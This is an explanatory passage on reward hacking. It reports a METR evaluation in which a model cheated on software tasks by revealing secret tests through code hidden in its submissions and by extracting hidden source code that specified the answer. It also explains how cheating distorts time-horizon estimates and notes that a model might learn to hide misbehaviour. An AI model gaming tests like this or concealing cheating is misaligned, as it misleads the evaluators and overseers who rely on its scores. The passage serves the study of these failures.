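More capable systems can exploit a test in less obvious ways. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes half the time. METR gave the model a set of software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

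METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
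| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 24 for the same model behavior, depending on how cheating is counted. The task's score is a proxy for what its designers wanted, a solution by permitted means. The two agree for honest attempts, but a cheating attempt can get full marks without solving the problem. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets high scores, while counting it as failure comes closer to measuring what the designers wanted.

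METR warns that none of the three figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The lowest depends on how much cheating METR detected, and it may be too low because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. The highest is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The figure that discards cheating attempts has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

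METR found that a capable system could reach highly rated outcomes that the designers had tried to rule out. It did not measure what optimization does to a proxy, since it didn't train the model and had no weaker and stronger versions of it to compare. The wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to hide it. Detected cheating is itself a proxy for total cheating, and training a model to reduce detected cheating may not reduce the total.

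### What such experiments can miss

A gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it may share the proxy's mistakes. If both rate flattery too highly, flattering answers raise the gold score and are counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also point out that their setup leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they actually want. Questions with a correct answer avoid both problems, but cover only a small part of what people value.

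The damage in these experiments was mild, partly because the systems had little opportunity to do more harm. They gave worse answers, failed at maths or cheated on a test, and researchers could discard the results and start again. The failure rates are therefore poor evidence of how much harm the same kind of error would cause in a system that controls something important.

Sampling could also miss very rare errors. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their proxies on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, about a million answers. If a proxy gave its highest score to one terrible answer in a billion, their sample would have about a 0.1% chance of containing one. A training run might find such an answer much sooner than random sampling would if similar answers also score well, because each step towards it makes the next step more likely.
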